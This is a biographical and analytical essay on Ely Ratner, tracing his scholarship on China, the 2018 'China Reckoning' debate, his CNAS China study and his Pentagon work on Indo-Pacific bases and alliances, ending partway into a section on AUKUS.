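# Ely Ratner: China scholar, CNAS executive and Pentagon Indo-Pacific chief

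## Education and first government posts, 1998–2017

Ely Ratner, born in 1977, is an American political scientist who works on US China policy and Asian security. From 2021 to 2025 he was assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for the region. He then became a principal at a research institute on great-power competition (The Marathon Initiative, *Ely Ratner*, 2025).

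Ratner's career matters mainly because it coincided with a change in U.S. policy toward China. Officials had hoped that trade and diplomacy would bring China into the existing order, but they came to treat it as a long-term rival. Ratner argued for this change in print, most prominently in a 2018 essay with the diplomat Kurt Campbell, and later held one of the offices that had to carry it out.

### Alliances, Taiwan and engagement

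US power in Asia rests on defense treaties. The *Statement of Dr. Ely Ratner* to a Senate committee (Ratner, 2021) lists the allies as Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand. Each deals chiefly with Washington, and no treaty obliges the Asian allies to defend one another, so people call the system "hub and spokes." Ratner told The Wire China, a news magazine, in June 2025 that the system dates from a time when US forces were supreme, China's were no threat, and the allies could do little beyond defending their own territory. Several of the treaties provide for consultation before any joint defense, which is a looser promise than the word "alliance" suggests.

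All this is meant to deter an opponent from attacking by persuading it that an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. A treaty alone does little to deter an attack, because the opponent also has to believe that American forces could arrive in time and that a president would send them. Arguments about Asian security therefore keep returning to where troops, ships and aircraft are.

Deterrence is most likely to be tested over Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that Beijing claims as part of China and has never ruled out taking by force. The United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It sells Taiwan arms but has no treaty that commits it to fight, so in his 2021 statement Ratner placed Taiwan in a network of "allies and partners" without naming it among the alliances.

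Ratner became known for criticizing the U.S. policy of engagement with China. In a January 2019 interview on War on the Rocks' *Jaw-Jaw* podcast, he traced the policy to the early and mid-1990s. During the Cold War, U.S. policymakers had viewed China largely in terms of their contest with the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse, they tried to draw China into world trade and institutions, believing that reform at home and restraint abroad would follow. Ratner warned against caricaturing this belief, saying that policymakers had expected gradual easing and opening, not Jeffersonian democracy by 1995. The United States also kept its alliances and deterrent forces throughout, so it never relied on engagement alone.

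*China's Illiberal Challenge*, a 2006 paper by Barma and Ratner, then both doctoral students, describes two mechanisms in the theory that greater wealth would make China more peaceful and democratic. A richer China would have more to lose from a war, and its growing middle class would demand a say in politics. Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, supplied the theory's slogan in 2005 by urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder". The opposing camp wanted containment, meaning hard diplomacy and, if necessary, punitive measures.

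A new US president replaces the upper layers of every department with political appointees. Many of those who leave go to research institutes, where they write about the policies they would like to see, and some return when their party regains the presidency. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007, is unusually open about its part in this. When Ratner left it for the White House, its chief executive, Michèle Flournoy, said in CNAS's (2015) announcement that preparing future leaders for public service was a key part of the mission. Ratner's new superior, Colin Kahl, had made the same move ten months earlier (CNAS, 2014).

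### Princeton, the Senate and Berkeley

Ratner graduated in 1998 from Princeton's school of public and international affairs. The political scientist Kathleen McNamara supervised Ratner's 115-page senior thesis, *Peace, Security, and Realpolitik*. It examined the effort to enlarge the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can each veto a resolution. That effort raised the question of how an institution founded in 1945 should make room for states that have since grown powerful, and Ratner would ask a similar question about China eight years later.

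In 2002 and 2003 Ratner worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which Joe Biden chaired until Republicans took the Senate in January 2003. He also worked in Biden's own Senate office. His official Pentagon biography, published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *Dr. Ely S. Ratner*, lists both jobs without dates, so it is hard to say how long he served. This work began a connection with Biden that led to later appointments.

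Ratner earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. In written answers published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Ely Ratner*, he said he had trained as an international security specialist and had lived and studied in China. His dissertation went beyond China and argued, according to IGCC's *Ely Ratner*, a University of California dissertation fellow page, that a country's transition to democracy often changes its foreign policy toward the United States, and that the direction of the change depends on whether Washington had backed the old regime.

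Ratner published the same argument, which rests on domestic politics, as *Reaping What You Sow* (2009) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. If the United States supported a dictator, the people who overthrow him have reason to resent it, and politicians in the new democracy can gain by keeping their distance. If Washington stayed apart from the regime or opposed it, the new leaders have no such grievance and can break with the past by turning toward the United States. In the Philippines, for example, Washington supported Ferdinand Marcos until 1986, and in 1991 the Senate of the restored democracy rejected a treaty that would have kept the American bases. Poland, where the United States had opposed the Communist government, joined NATO ten years after its transition.

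To test this, Ratner built a dataset in which each entry pairs one country with the United States in one year, from 1950 to 2000, and analyzed it with Markov transition regressions. Models of this kind estimate the chance that a country changes position, given where it stood the year before. In the simplest version, where $y_t$ is 1 if the country is aligned with the United States in year $t$ and 0 if it is not, the general form is

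$$\Pr(y_t = 1 \mid y_{t-1}) = F(x_t\beta + y_{t-1}\,x_t\alpha)$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the possible causes and $F$ turns the total into a probability. The coefficients $\beta$ describe how unaligned countries become aligned, and $\beta + \alpha$ describe how aligned countries stay aligned. Ratner's argument implies that democratization and earlier US support will matter in combination, so the key term is their product.

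That product was a powerful predictor. Democratizing countries commonly moved toward the United States if they had not received earlier US support, but rarely did if they had. The result is a little narrower than the title suggests, because a country that doesn't move closer hasn't necessarily moved away.

There are at least two reasons for caution. Dictatorships that Washington supported were often close to it already, which left less room for a positive shift, and how far the model corrects for this depends on the measure of alignment. The period also includes 1989–1991, when a group of Communist states democratized and turned west as Soviet power collapsed. All of them count as cases without US support, and the collapse itself could explain a good part of their turn.

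The finding seems at odds with Ratner's later reputation. Taken at face value, it suggests that a democratic China might well move closer to the United States, which is roughly what supporters of engagement hoped. He disagreed with them about whether growth and trade would make China democratic.

### Early papers on China and the liberal order

In a 2006 essay, Ratner and Naazneen Barma, a fellow doctoral student at Berkeley, argued that hardliners were wrong to focus on China's missiles and moderates were wrong to focus on its trade, because the larger threat was ideological. They wrote that China offered poor countries "illiberal capitalism", which combines free markets with unfree politics, and "illiberal sovereignty", the doctrine that outsiders have no business judging what a government does within its borders.

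Angola was their best case. The International Monetary Fund had been pressing the government to clean up a corrupt oil sector, and seemed to be making progress, when China's Eximbank provided a $2 billion credit line without such conditions. The fund lost most of its leverage. By the first half of 2006, Angola had overtaken Saudi Arabia as China's largest oil supplier. To protect its large oil investments in Sudan, China shielded the government from heavy Security Council penalties over the killing in Darfur. Friendly governments repaid such help by siding with China over Taiwan, and at least seven African states had switched recognition to Beijing since the early 1990s.

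These cases show convincingly that Chinese money weakened Western conditions on aid, but they are weaker evidence that other countries were adopting a Chinese *model*. The essay supports that second claim largely with admiring remarks from Bolivia's president, Iran's conservative press and the head of Nigeria's Senate, and rulers who want loans have reason to praise China. Barma and Ratner conceded that China was not forcing its system on anyone.

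Their remedies look surprising next to Ratner's later work. They wanted the United States to finish the stalled Doha round of world trade talks, give more foreign aid, reduce inequality at home and close the gap between its values and its conduct at Guantánamo Bay and in Iraq. They acknowledged that balancing China's power was important but proposed nothing about military forces or bases.

Barma and Ratner then joined the Berkeley political scientist Steven Weber to write *A World Without the West*, which appeared in *The National Interest* in the summer of 2007. The three argued that China, India and Russia were "routing around" the West by trading, investing and building institutions among themselves, taking what they needed from it and making it steadily less relevant. Most analysts, they wrote, had assumed that rising powers must either fight the American-led order or join it. The idea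 fits some of these countries better than others. By 2025 Ratner was describing India to The Wire China as close to Japan and active with the United States in the four-country group known as the Quad, while keeping its ties to Russia and the developing world.

The same three authors went further in March 2013 with *The Mythical Liberal Order*. They defined a liberal order as a world in which most countries, most of the time, follow rules that add to collective security, shared economic gains and human rights. By that standard, they wrote, there had never been much of one. Russia and China had just vetoed action on Syria for the third time in nine months, there was no meaningful climate agreement, and the decade-old trade round had stalled. The postwar system had achieved its original aims of avoiding a third world war and a collapse of trade, but they considered those aims modest. They credited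 the further gains, the globalization of trade and capital and some progress on human rights, more to national power and interest than to any liberal order.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2006 essay, which described democratic liberalism as the dominant model and China as its first coherent challenger since the Soviet Union. By 2013 the argument was that China was only exposing how frail the framework had always been. The practical advice also changed, from defending an order to building one from the ground up. *Is the Weakness of the Liberal Order Overblown?* (2013), a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, attributed both of the three-author papers to a pessimism that suited the mood of the time and might come to look dated. The pessimists have so far been closer to right on the narrower question of whether rising powers would accept American rules.

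In the 2019 podcast, Ratner said he had been arguing for a decade that the interests of China's Communist Party were incompatible with those of the United States. His early papers partly support this, although the military side of the argument came later. In 2006 he and Barma were already writing that those who hoped China would become a "responsible stakeholder" overlooked the parallel order Beijing had begun to design.

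### From RAND to the vice president's office

From 2009 to 2011 Ratner was an associate political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US military. His biographies list the job title but not the projects he worked on.

In 2011 and 2012, Ratner worked in the State Department's Office of Chinese and Mongolian Affairs, usually called the China desk, where officers follow daily events, draft memos and talking points, and coordinate with embassies. USCC's *Ely Ratner*, a biography from the congressional commission on US-China economic and security relations, describes him as the lead political officer for China's external relations in Asia. He held the post on an international affairs fellowship, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Charles A. Kupchan and Ely Ratner Join CFR as Senior Fellows*, so it was a scholar's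 temporary spell in government rather than the start of a diplomatic career. He started soon after what he later identified as the first hardening of American views of China, around 2010, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton spoke up at a regional security forum in Southeast Asia and competition in the South China Sea was growing.

He moved to CNAS in 2012 as a senior fellow and deputy director of its Asia-Pacific security program. The program's research covered the Obama administration's "rebalancing" of attention and forces toward Asia, China's future security strategy, and disputes over islands and waters. The July 2015 CNAS announcement lists Ratner as the program's director, while the later official biographies all list him as deputy director. He may have been promoted shortly before leaving, or the press office may have shortened the title.

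Ratner's appointment as deputy national security adviser to Vice President Biden was announced on July 20, 2015. A vice president runs no department and influences policy mostly by advising the president and taking part in the administration's debates, so the staff's work is largely preparation. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Ratner said he helped run Biden's national security staff and prepared the vice president for travel, speeches, and meetings and calls with foreign leaders. He also regularly represented the office at the Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the departments discuss policy before it reaches the cabinet. His job covered global issues, with particular attention to China, the South China Sea, North Korea and the Asian alliances, according to a biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China.

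What Ratner advised is much harder to establish. The accounts of the job come from him or from biographies his employers supplied, and they list his duties but not the positions he took. China was then turning newly built islands in the South China Sea into military bases, and Ratner has since said that by Obama's second term the gap between expectations and Chinese conduct had become too wide to avoid. On the podcast he said that he had been "calling balls and strikes differently" from the experts who still expected China to liberalize. He may well have been, and the papers of 2006 to 2013 make it plausible, but they cannot show what he said in the Deputies Committee or whether Biden agreed. The post ended with the Obama administration in January 2017, and on February 21 Ratner joined the Council on Foreign Relations as a senior fellow in China studies.

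## The argument that engagement with China had failed, 2017–2020

At the Council on Foreign Relations, where he held a China fellowship named after Maurice R. Greenberg, Ratner wrote for people who make policy or vote on it. In the summer of 2017, he published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on stopping China's advance in the South China Sea. A far better known essay, written with Kurt Campbell, followed in February 2018. Campbell had been the State Department's top Asia official from 2009 to 2013 and had co-founded CNAS with Michèle Flournoy.

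Ratner soon returned to CNAS. *Blunting China's Economic Coercion* (2018), his statement to a Senate subcommittee that July, gives his title as vice president and director of studies. By January 2019 he was executive vice president, and he stayed until he left for the Pentagon in 2021. The post put him on the executive team and in charge of the center's research agenda, publications and research staff. It was largely a management job, which helps explain why his largest work there has thirteen authors.

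### "The China Reckoning"

Campbell and Ratner (2018), in *The China Reckoning*, blamed the disappointments of US China policy on Washington's "outsize sense of its ability to determine China's course". They faulted free traders and financiers for expecting markets to open China up, integrationists for expecting international institutions to restrain it, and hawks for believing that lasting American military superiority would keep its power in check. Though these groups disagreed about almost everything else, they all assumed that American choices would largely determine what China did.

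The essay then examines each expectation, beginning with the belief that more trade would keep the Chinese economy liberalizing. Trade between the United States and China grew from less than $8 billion in 1986 to over $578 billion in 2016, but liberalization had stalled since the early 2000s, and the state was tightening its hold on the economy.

Economic growth was also supposed to make China's politics more open. Campbell and Ratner cited a 2013 internal memo, known as Document No. 9, in which the Communist Party warned that "Western constitutional democracy" and "universal values" were a cover for efforts to weaken China and even break it up. A party that believes this has strong reason to resist political opening, however rich the country becomes.

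The military expectation, held mostly by hawks, was that Beijing would see no point in competing if the United States stayed far enough ahead and helped China's neighbors balance against it. Instead, China modernized its forces to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance and built up its position in the South China Sea.

Campbell and Ratner turned last to the international order. China had joined the World Trade Organization and the other main economic bodies, and they accepted that it participated fully in them. But it also worked against the US alliance system in Asia, set up its own institutions, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and rejected a 2016 ruling by a tribunal in The Hague against its claims in the South China Sea.

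The evidence on politics is the strongest of the four, and the evidence on order is the weakest, partly because it depends on how the order is defined. If the order includes American alliances that exclude China, China can't fully accept it without accepting a military system partly directed at China.

As an alternative, Campbell and Ratner offered Washington an attitude more than a program, with no budget, no change in where troops were stationed and no list of laws. They wanted Washington to have more humility about its ability to change China and to pay more attention to America's own power and behavior. They ruled out trying to isolate or weaken China, and warned that Donald Trump's policies risked being "confrontational without being competitive".

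### The replies, and Johnston's case

*Foreign Affairs* ran six replies in its July/August issue, under the title *Did America Get China Wrong?* (Wang, Roy and colleagues, 2018). The replies do not form a single opposing case, and some contradict each other.

J. Stapleton Roy, US ambassador to China from 1991 to 1995, argued that the essay had confused the values Washington cites to justify its policies with the interests that determine them. Richard Nixon wrote in 1967 about the need to transform China, but as president he used the opening to Beijing to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. Roy had taken part in the secret talks that led to diplomatic relations in 1979, and recalled the same motive there.

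Joseph Nye, who supervised the Pentagon's East Asia review in 1994, wrote that the West did bet in the following years on China moving toward democracy and a market economy. This supports Campbell and Ratner on the point that Roy disputed. The theory was that a middle class would bring political change, with the turning point near an annual income of $10,000 per person. In defense of the policy, Nye argued that the Clinton administration had hedged the bet by reviving the alliance with Japan, where the United States still kept 50,000 troops, and that the theory might need decades more before it could be judged wrong.

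Thomas Christensen, a former State Department official, and Patricia Kim disputed the word "failure". They credited US policy with drawing a reluctant China into pressing Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programs, and with protecting Taiwan while it became rich and democratic. They noted that US exports to China had grown faster than US imports from it since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They also objected that the essay treated almost any growth in Chinese influence as a challenge to the international order. Its practical advice, they said, was to keep a strong presence in Asia and avoid unnecessary confrontation, which every administration since Nixon's had favored. In February, a colleague of Ratner's at the Council had made a related argument in ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a 'Reckoning'?*, writing that unwelcome developments in China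 proved US policy had failed only if Washington had the power to decide how China turned out, had no successes to show, and could be sure that China's political evolution was over.

Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton professor who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney, criticized the argument from the other side. He and Ratner had been the two witnesses at the House Armed Services Committee's February hearing, published as *Strategic Competition with China* (2018). Friedberg argued that saying all sides had erred was too easy on the optimists. Some defense analysts had warned since the 1990s that precision missiles could offset American superiority in the western Pacific, and writers such as James Mann and Minxin Pei had foreseen China's repressive turn.

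Campbell and Ratner replied in the same issue. They regretted not giving more space to the policy's achievements, including the opening that reshaped the Cold War, and agreed that climate cooperation and stability across the Taiwan Strait were also achievements. They denied having called the policy an utter failure or its makers naive, and said that many of the old judgments had been reasonable at the time. But they maintained that assumptions about how China would change had been "deeply embedded in the fabric of U.S. policymaking". They told Friedberg that skeptics had existed but had never prevailed, and that Washington had returned to the same approach after each shock, from the Soviet collapse to Xi Jinping's rise in 2012.

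They added that Beijing had conceded more on North Korea and trade in response to Trump's threats than it often had in decades of respectful diplomacy. That claim rested on about eighteen months of evidence and is the weakest part of the reply. They acknowledged that they had deliberately left policy proposals out of the essay, which was meant to question the old consensus.

The most careful challenge came a year later, too late for their reply to address. In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, examined what officials had said in the 1990s. He distinguished between Chinese society and the Chinese state, which critics of engagement tend to conflate. Officials expected society to liberalize as people who traded and traveled came to want more choice and a more responsive government, but they did not promise that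 the state would follow. Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, told the Senate in 1997 that progress on political rights would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, Bill Clinton's national security adviser, said that commercial diplomacy was not an adequate human rights policy.

Johnston also rejected the idea of a single liberal order. China strongly supports the rules on sovereignty and the United Nations, opposes those on political rights and has a mixed record on trade. In 1997 Clinton had named six fields where engagement should draw China in, among them open trade, arms control and the environment. Johnston judged that China had moved toward existing rules in all of them except human rights. He also considered what might have happened without engagement. China could plausibly have been a hostile nuclear power outside most institutions, arming faster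 and helping North Korea and Iran develop nuclear weapons.

Johnston's reading of the speeches seriously weakens the cruder versions of the argument, such as Vice President Mike Pence's in October 2018. It weakens Campbell and Ratner's version less. Johnston quotes them as writing that "engagers" foresaw inevitable openness, but the phrase in their essay refers to free traders and financiers. He considers only the executive branch, while they were describing a whole policy debate. They had also written, in their earlier 2018 reply, that engagement rested on modest expectations of gradual reform.

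Some of Johnston's evidence also raises problems for his argument. Clinton said in early 1997 that a growing spirit of liberty in China was "inevitable", which Johnston reads as a prediction of pressure on the regime, not of democracy. He also cites OECD figures on barriers to trade in services, in which eight sectors became more open between 2014 and 2018 and ten became less open. He explains that most of the increases in barriers were small and that the average barrier fell somewhat, but the figures are at least compatible with the claim that opening had stalled.

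The question about a world without engagement also doesn't address Ratner's own position, because he never held that the United States should have refused to engage. He told the House in 2018 that the policy was valid as long as there were signs, or at least enough ambiguity, that it was working. He needs to show that Washington should have changed course sooner, and what would have happened if China had been isolated since the 1990s is not very relevant to that. Johnston's point about many orders is harder to answer, because Ratner kept calling China "revisionist" without saying which rules he meant and how much weight each should carry.

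MacroPolo (2019) studied public sources from the Clinton years and found that engagement had real successes, even though it did not make Beijing a full partner. Four years after the essay, The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* called it "seminal" but disagreed with it, arguing that engagement had not succeeded *yet*.

### Requests to Congress

Ratner went further than the essay within two days. On February 15, 2018, he told the House Armed Services Committee that the United States was losing a geopolitical competition, mainly because only China was competing. In *Rising to the China Challenge*, Ratner (2018) argued that if nobody resisted, Beijing would shut the United States out of Asia, coerce its neighbors and spread authoritarian methods. The danger he saw was Chinese control of the region, with China's military administering the South and East China Seas, Taiwan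 absorbed in practice, and neighbors too intimidated to protest. He did not object to China becoming more powerful, or even the most powerful country in the region.

Ratner therefore asked Congress to put defense money into competition with China and move scarce assets, such as surveillance aircraft, out of the Middle East and Africa. He opposed a war of choice with North Korea or Iran, which he said would forfeit the contest with China. He pointed out that a program to help Southeast Asian countries monitor their own waters had $425 million over five years, while foreign forces in Afghanistan and the Middle East received billions. More than $3 trillion of trade crossed the South China Sea each year, and he wanted a quarterly public report on Chinese conduct there, with declassified aerial photographs. He reasoned that Beijing might hesitate to harass fishermen if the pictures were bound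 to reach the front pages of regional newspapers.

Ratner gave trade nearly as much weight as military strength. Trump had withdrawn from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that excluded China, and Ratner called this America's biggest strategic mistake in Asia in at least a decade. He argued that countries which saw no economic alternative to China were already giving way to it on security.

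The Senate version, in January 2019, was more systematic. In *Blunting China's Illiberal Order*, Ratner (2019) made twenty requests of the Armed Services Committee: eight economic, six ideological and six on security. He had scaled back his trade request to what was politically feasible, asking only for hearings on the costs and benefits of rejoining the Pacific trade agreement. He opposed blanket tariffs on Chinese goods as a tax on American businesses and consumers, favoring targeted tariffs, investment restrictions, export controls and prosecutions instead. He also wanted Congress to limit the president's power to impose national-security tariffs on allies.

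Two of his requests were soon met. He asked Washington to state that its defense treaty with the Philippines covers the South China Sea, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said so in Manila about a month later. He also called for passing the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, aimed at the mass internment of Muslims in Xinjiang, and it became law in June 2020. Others had backed both ideas too. The United States has not rejoined the trade agreement.

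Ratner told senators that strategy could no longer depend on changing China and that the contest was "ultimately about us, not them". But he also asked them to fund ways around China's internet censorship, and suggested that US broadcasts publicize Xi's economic mismanagement. He presented this as a way to speak to the Chinese people when it mattered, but it seems inconsistent with the rest of his program, because there is little reason to do it without some hope of influencing Chinese politics.

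### The study for Congress

In the 2019 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets military policy, Congress called for an independent assessment of the conditions needed to carry out the Pentagon's 2018 strategy in the Indo-Pacific, with particular attention to bases, access and alliances. CNAS delivered the assessment on December 6, 2019. According to CNAS (2019), it contained nearly 100 recommendations in seven areas: conventional deterrence, technology, economic power, diplomacy, ideology, digital freedom and talent. CNAS released the public version on January 28, 2020, under the title Ratner had already used for his House testimony.

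*Rising to the China Challenge* (Ratner, Kliman and colleagues, 2019) covered the whole government, not only the Pentagon, a much wider scope than Congress had asked for. Six junior researchers assisted the thirteen authors. Members of the team had served under George W. Bush, Obama and Trump, and several, including Rush Doshi, Peter Harrell and Daleep Singh, later joined the Biden White House.

Their six principles restate much of the testimony. China should be an organizing priority of foreign policy, with somewhat lower priority for other regions. Strategy has to coordinate military, economic, technological and diplomatic policy, since strength in one area strengthens the others. America's competitiveness will matter more than anything it does to China. The United States must compete to win allies as well as compete alongside them, and write new rules for issues the postwar ones don't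 cover. The last principle is that there is no easy solution. Ratner and colleagues expected a period of sharper tension before any stable balance, and wanted leaders to tell the public about the costs.

CNAS's *Rising to the China Challenge* (2020) warned that the regional military balance might tip toward China by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and in some scenarios might already have done so. It described a Chinese method called "systems destruction warfare", which attacks the satellites, data links and command posts that guide American weapons to their targets. Making those networks harder to disable "might be the single most effective step" toward stronger deterrence. The report proposed research on artificial intelligence to recognize targets and to help sensors and networks cope with jamming. It also recommended that aircraft be able to operate from dozens of airfields, so that missile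 strikes on a few large bases could not ground them. These proposals were meant to stop an attack from succeeding, because Beijing might accept heavy punishment if it expected to win.

### AI and chips

Ratner and colleagues thought China was "racing ahead" in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and genomics. Their technology chapter proposes measures to speed American research and slow the flow of technology to China.

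They asked for more public spending on research and for government help with AI in particular. They wanted the government to make more of its own data and computing resources available, because training an AI system takes large amounts of both, and most universities and small firms, unlike big companies, did not have them. The government would also work on technical standards and agreed ways to measure how well a system performs, and watch for emerging developments. Allies would pool their efforts in an "alliance innovation base". In the chapter on talent, they also asked for a higher cap on H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers, and no cap for holders of advanced degrees.

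American companies design many of the most advanced chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea, within reach of Chinese forces, make most of them. The study therefore recommends securing semiconductor supply chains. It also recommends diversifying sources of rare earth minerals.

The study also recommends multilateral export controls on chip-making equipment, along with federal money for the next generation of hardware. A country that cannot buy advanced chips may learn to make them, but only if it can get the equipment, and a handful of companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate that market. If only the United States restricted sales, Chinese factories could buy some of what they needed elsewhere, and American firms would lose the revenue that pays for their research.

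For certain other products, the study recommends basing controls on end use. The same component can go into a hospital scanner or a missile, so officials would consider how the buyer plans to use it as well as what it is. This distinction is sensible in principle but hard to enforce, since a buyer can lie or resell. The study also calls for adding more companies linked to the PLA to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods. CNAS accepts that stronger controls will mean some loss of efficiency and openness, and speaks of balancing "selective decoupling" against continued interdependence.

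Much of this became policy. In April 2020 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on exports to military users in China. The defense act that took effect in January 2021 set up a task force to plan a national AI research resource that would give researchers data and computing. A pilot opened three years later. The same act required the government's standards institute to write a framework for managing AI risks. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It acted alone at first, contrary to the study's advice, but Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own equipment controls in 2023. The visa cap did not change under Biden.

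These measures can't be traced to CNAS, because similar ideas were circulating widely. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in the same 2019 defense act, recommended many of the same things. The commission's released papers include copies of "The China Reckoning" and the replies to it. This is evidence that the commission had access to the debate, but not that the essay changed anyone's mind.

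In the study, Ratner and his colleagues wrote that attempts to build "an explicitly anti-China alliance will fail". They argued that every country in the region saw China, to some degree, as both an economic opportunity and a permanent neighbor, and would not join an alliance against it. Most also did not want to live under Chinese dominance, but they doubted that the United States would stay. The study therefore recommended looser ties: regular talks among the American, Japanese and Australian national security advisers, shared surveillance of Southeast Asian waters, and exemptions from US sanctions for countries that bought Russian weapons to balance against China. India was the most important of these countries, and Ratner and his colleagues wanted Washington to help it create military problems for China that would draw the PLA's attention away from the western Pacific.

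## Running Asia policy at the Pentagon, 2021–2025

Ratner started work at the Pentagon on January 20, 2021, the day of Biden's inauguration, as a special assistant to the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. On February 10, Biden announced a Defense Department China Task Force led by Ratner. He worked on it until the Senate could consider him for a permanent post.

### The China Task Force

The task force had four months to assess all of the department's work on China and recommend priorities. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Biden Announces DOD China Task Force*, its fifteen members would cover strategy, ways of fighting, technology, the makeup and placement of forces, intelligence, alliances, and defense relations with China. They came from the secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the armed services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies. According to The Washington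 Times (2021), Ratner told reporters that he was not creating another layer of bureaucracy and that the group would "hand the baton off" when it finished. It would brief Pentagon leaders and discuss its findings with Congress, but The Diplomat (2021) noted that it would publish no report.

On June 9 Austin issued a directive based on the group's work. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said the task force had found a "say-do gap", meaning that the department called China its first priority but did not give it matching attention and resources. The group had by then grown to 23 members, according to Stars and Stripes' *Pentagon implements China Task Force recommendations to close gap between DOD priorities* (2021). Austin gave parts of the department 30, 45 or 60 days, or sometimes longer, to submit plans. He ordered changes to the education of officers and civilian staff, and said he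 would oversee the department's China policies, operations and intelligence himself.

The Pentagon kept the task force's findings and most of the orders secret, which makes the results hard to judge. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that the recommendations did not amount to a strategy and that the task force had endorsed no budget or weapons program, according to the South China Morning Post's *US Defence Department winds up China task force, keeping recommendations classified*. Republicans were already complaining that Biden's defense budget was essentially flat, as Defense One's *China Is Our No. 1 Priority. Start Acting Like It* (2021) reported. A directive about education and process could not resolve that complaint.

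Ratner gave a blunter account in 2026, on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* podcast. After hundreds of interviews, he said, the team had found "pockets of excellence" but a serious coordination problem. He said the services, the Joint Staff and the secretary's civilian staff were each doing different things, while the regional commanders ran their own fiefdoms. He thought the Pentagon needed a central body to coordinate them and put choices before its leaders, as the National Security Council does for the president. The public part of Austin's directive did not create one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Directive on China Task Force Recommendations* left the work to "normal Departmental structures", with new processes where necessary, and the task force disbanded.

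### The confirmation and the office

Biden had nominated Ratner for assistant secretary on April 21, according to *Ely Ratner Special Assistant to the Secretary of Defense China*, a profile by ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US-China relations. At his confirmation hearing on June 16, Ratner said his top priority would be to position the department to compete with China, and that war was "by no means inevitable". The Senate approved him by unanimous consent on July 22, along with five other Pentagon nominees, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2021). Austin swore him in three days later on an Air Force plane bound for Southeast Asia, according to Army Times' *Pentagon adding new China and tech chiefs* (2021).

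In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Ratner described the job as mostly advising, coordinating and overseeing. The assistant secretary advises the secretary of defense and the under secretary for policy. Colin Kahl was under secretary at first, so Ratner was again working under him. The office manages daily defense relations with governments in the region, oversees arms sales and military aid, and represents the Pentagon in meetings with other departments. It also gives military planners political guidance, including the objectives a war plan should achieve.

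Very little of what follows was Ratner's decision alone. His office commands no forces; the admiral in charge of Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii does. The armed services buy the weapons, the State Department approves arms sales, and Congress provides the money. Allied governments can refuse access to their territory.

Ratner's office was also responsible for Afghanistan. He had listed the withdrawal first, ahead of China, among the challenges he described to the committee. Kabul fell to the Taliban three weeks after he was sworn in.

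### Bases and access

Most American forces in Asia were at large bases in Japan and South Korea, within range of Chinese missiles. Ratner wanted smaller units to be able to operate from many more places, as the CNAS study had recommended. In March 2021, military officers described a similar idea to Defense One as "fewer bases, more places".

The largest change came in the Philippines, whose Senate had ended the old American bases in 1991. President Rodrigo Duterte had threatened to cancel the agreement that lets US troops visit, but he dropped the threat in July 2021, when Austin visited Manila on the trip that began with Ratner's swearing-in. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., went much further. In February 2023 the two governments announced that US forces could use four Philippine bases beyond the existing five, and in April they named them. Three are in northern Luzon, the part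 of the country closest to Taiwan, and the fourth is on Balabac, an island at the edge of the South China Sea. The Americans may build facilities there and rotate troops through, but the bases remain Philippine. In May the two defense departments agreed on guidelines confirming that the defense treaty covers attacks on either country's forces, including coast guards, anywhere in the South China Sea.

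In December 2022 Japan decided to raise defense spending to 2 percent of national income by 2027 and buy missiles that could strike targets far from Japan. The next month, Japan and the United States agreed to reorganize a U.S. Marine regiment on Okinawa into a smaller force that could move among the islands with anti-ship missiles. The change took effect that November. In July 2024 the United States announced that it would turn its military headquarters in Japan, which had mostly administered the forces there, into one that could direct operations.

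Australia agreed to more visits by American aircraft and to upgrades at its northern airfields. Papua New Guinea signed a defense cooperation agreement in May 2023 that gave US forces access to agreed ports and airfields, including the Lombrum naval base on Manus Island. Secretary of State Antony Blinken signed for the United States. The United States had been paying closer attention to the Pacific islands since the neighboring Solomon Islands reached a security pact with China in April 2022.

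Ratner has said that his office worked on the design of the new arrangements in all four countries. In a 2025 conversation with Elizabeth Economy for the Hoover Institution, he also credited changes in the region, saying the administration had been "riding a wave of trends". Five or ten years earlier, American officials had used meetings to warn their partners about China, and now the partners were describing China in much the same way. The Philippines had turned from internal security to external defense, and Australia had stopped treating China as a distant problem. His explanation seems right, and it limits how much credit any American official can take. If Duterte had still been in power and uninterested, a better plan from Ratner's office would probably not have opened any new sites.

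### AUKUS and the three-way partnership with Japan and South Korea

The leaders of Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021, less than two months after Ratner took office. Its main purpose is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines without nuclear weapons. Under the March 2023 plan, American and British submarines would begin rotating through a base in Western Australia as early as 2027. Australia would buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new class with Britain.

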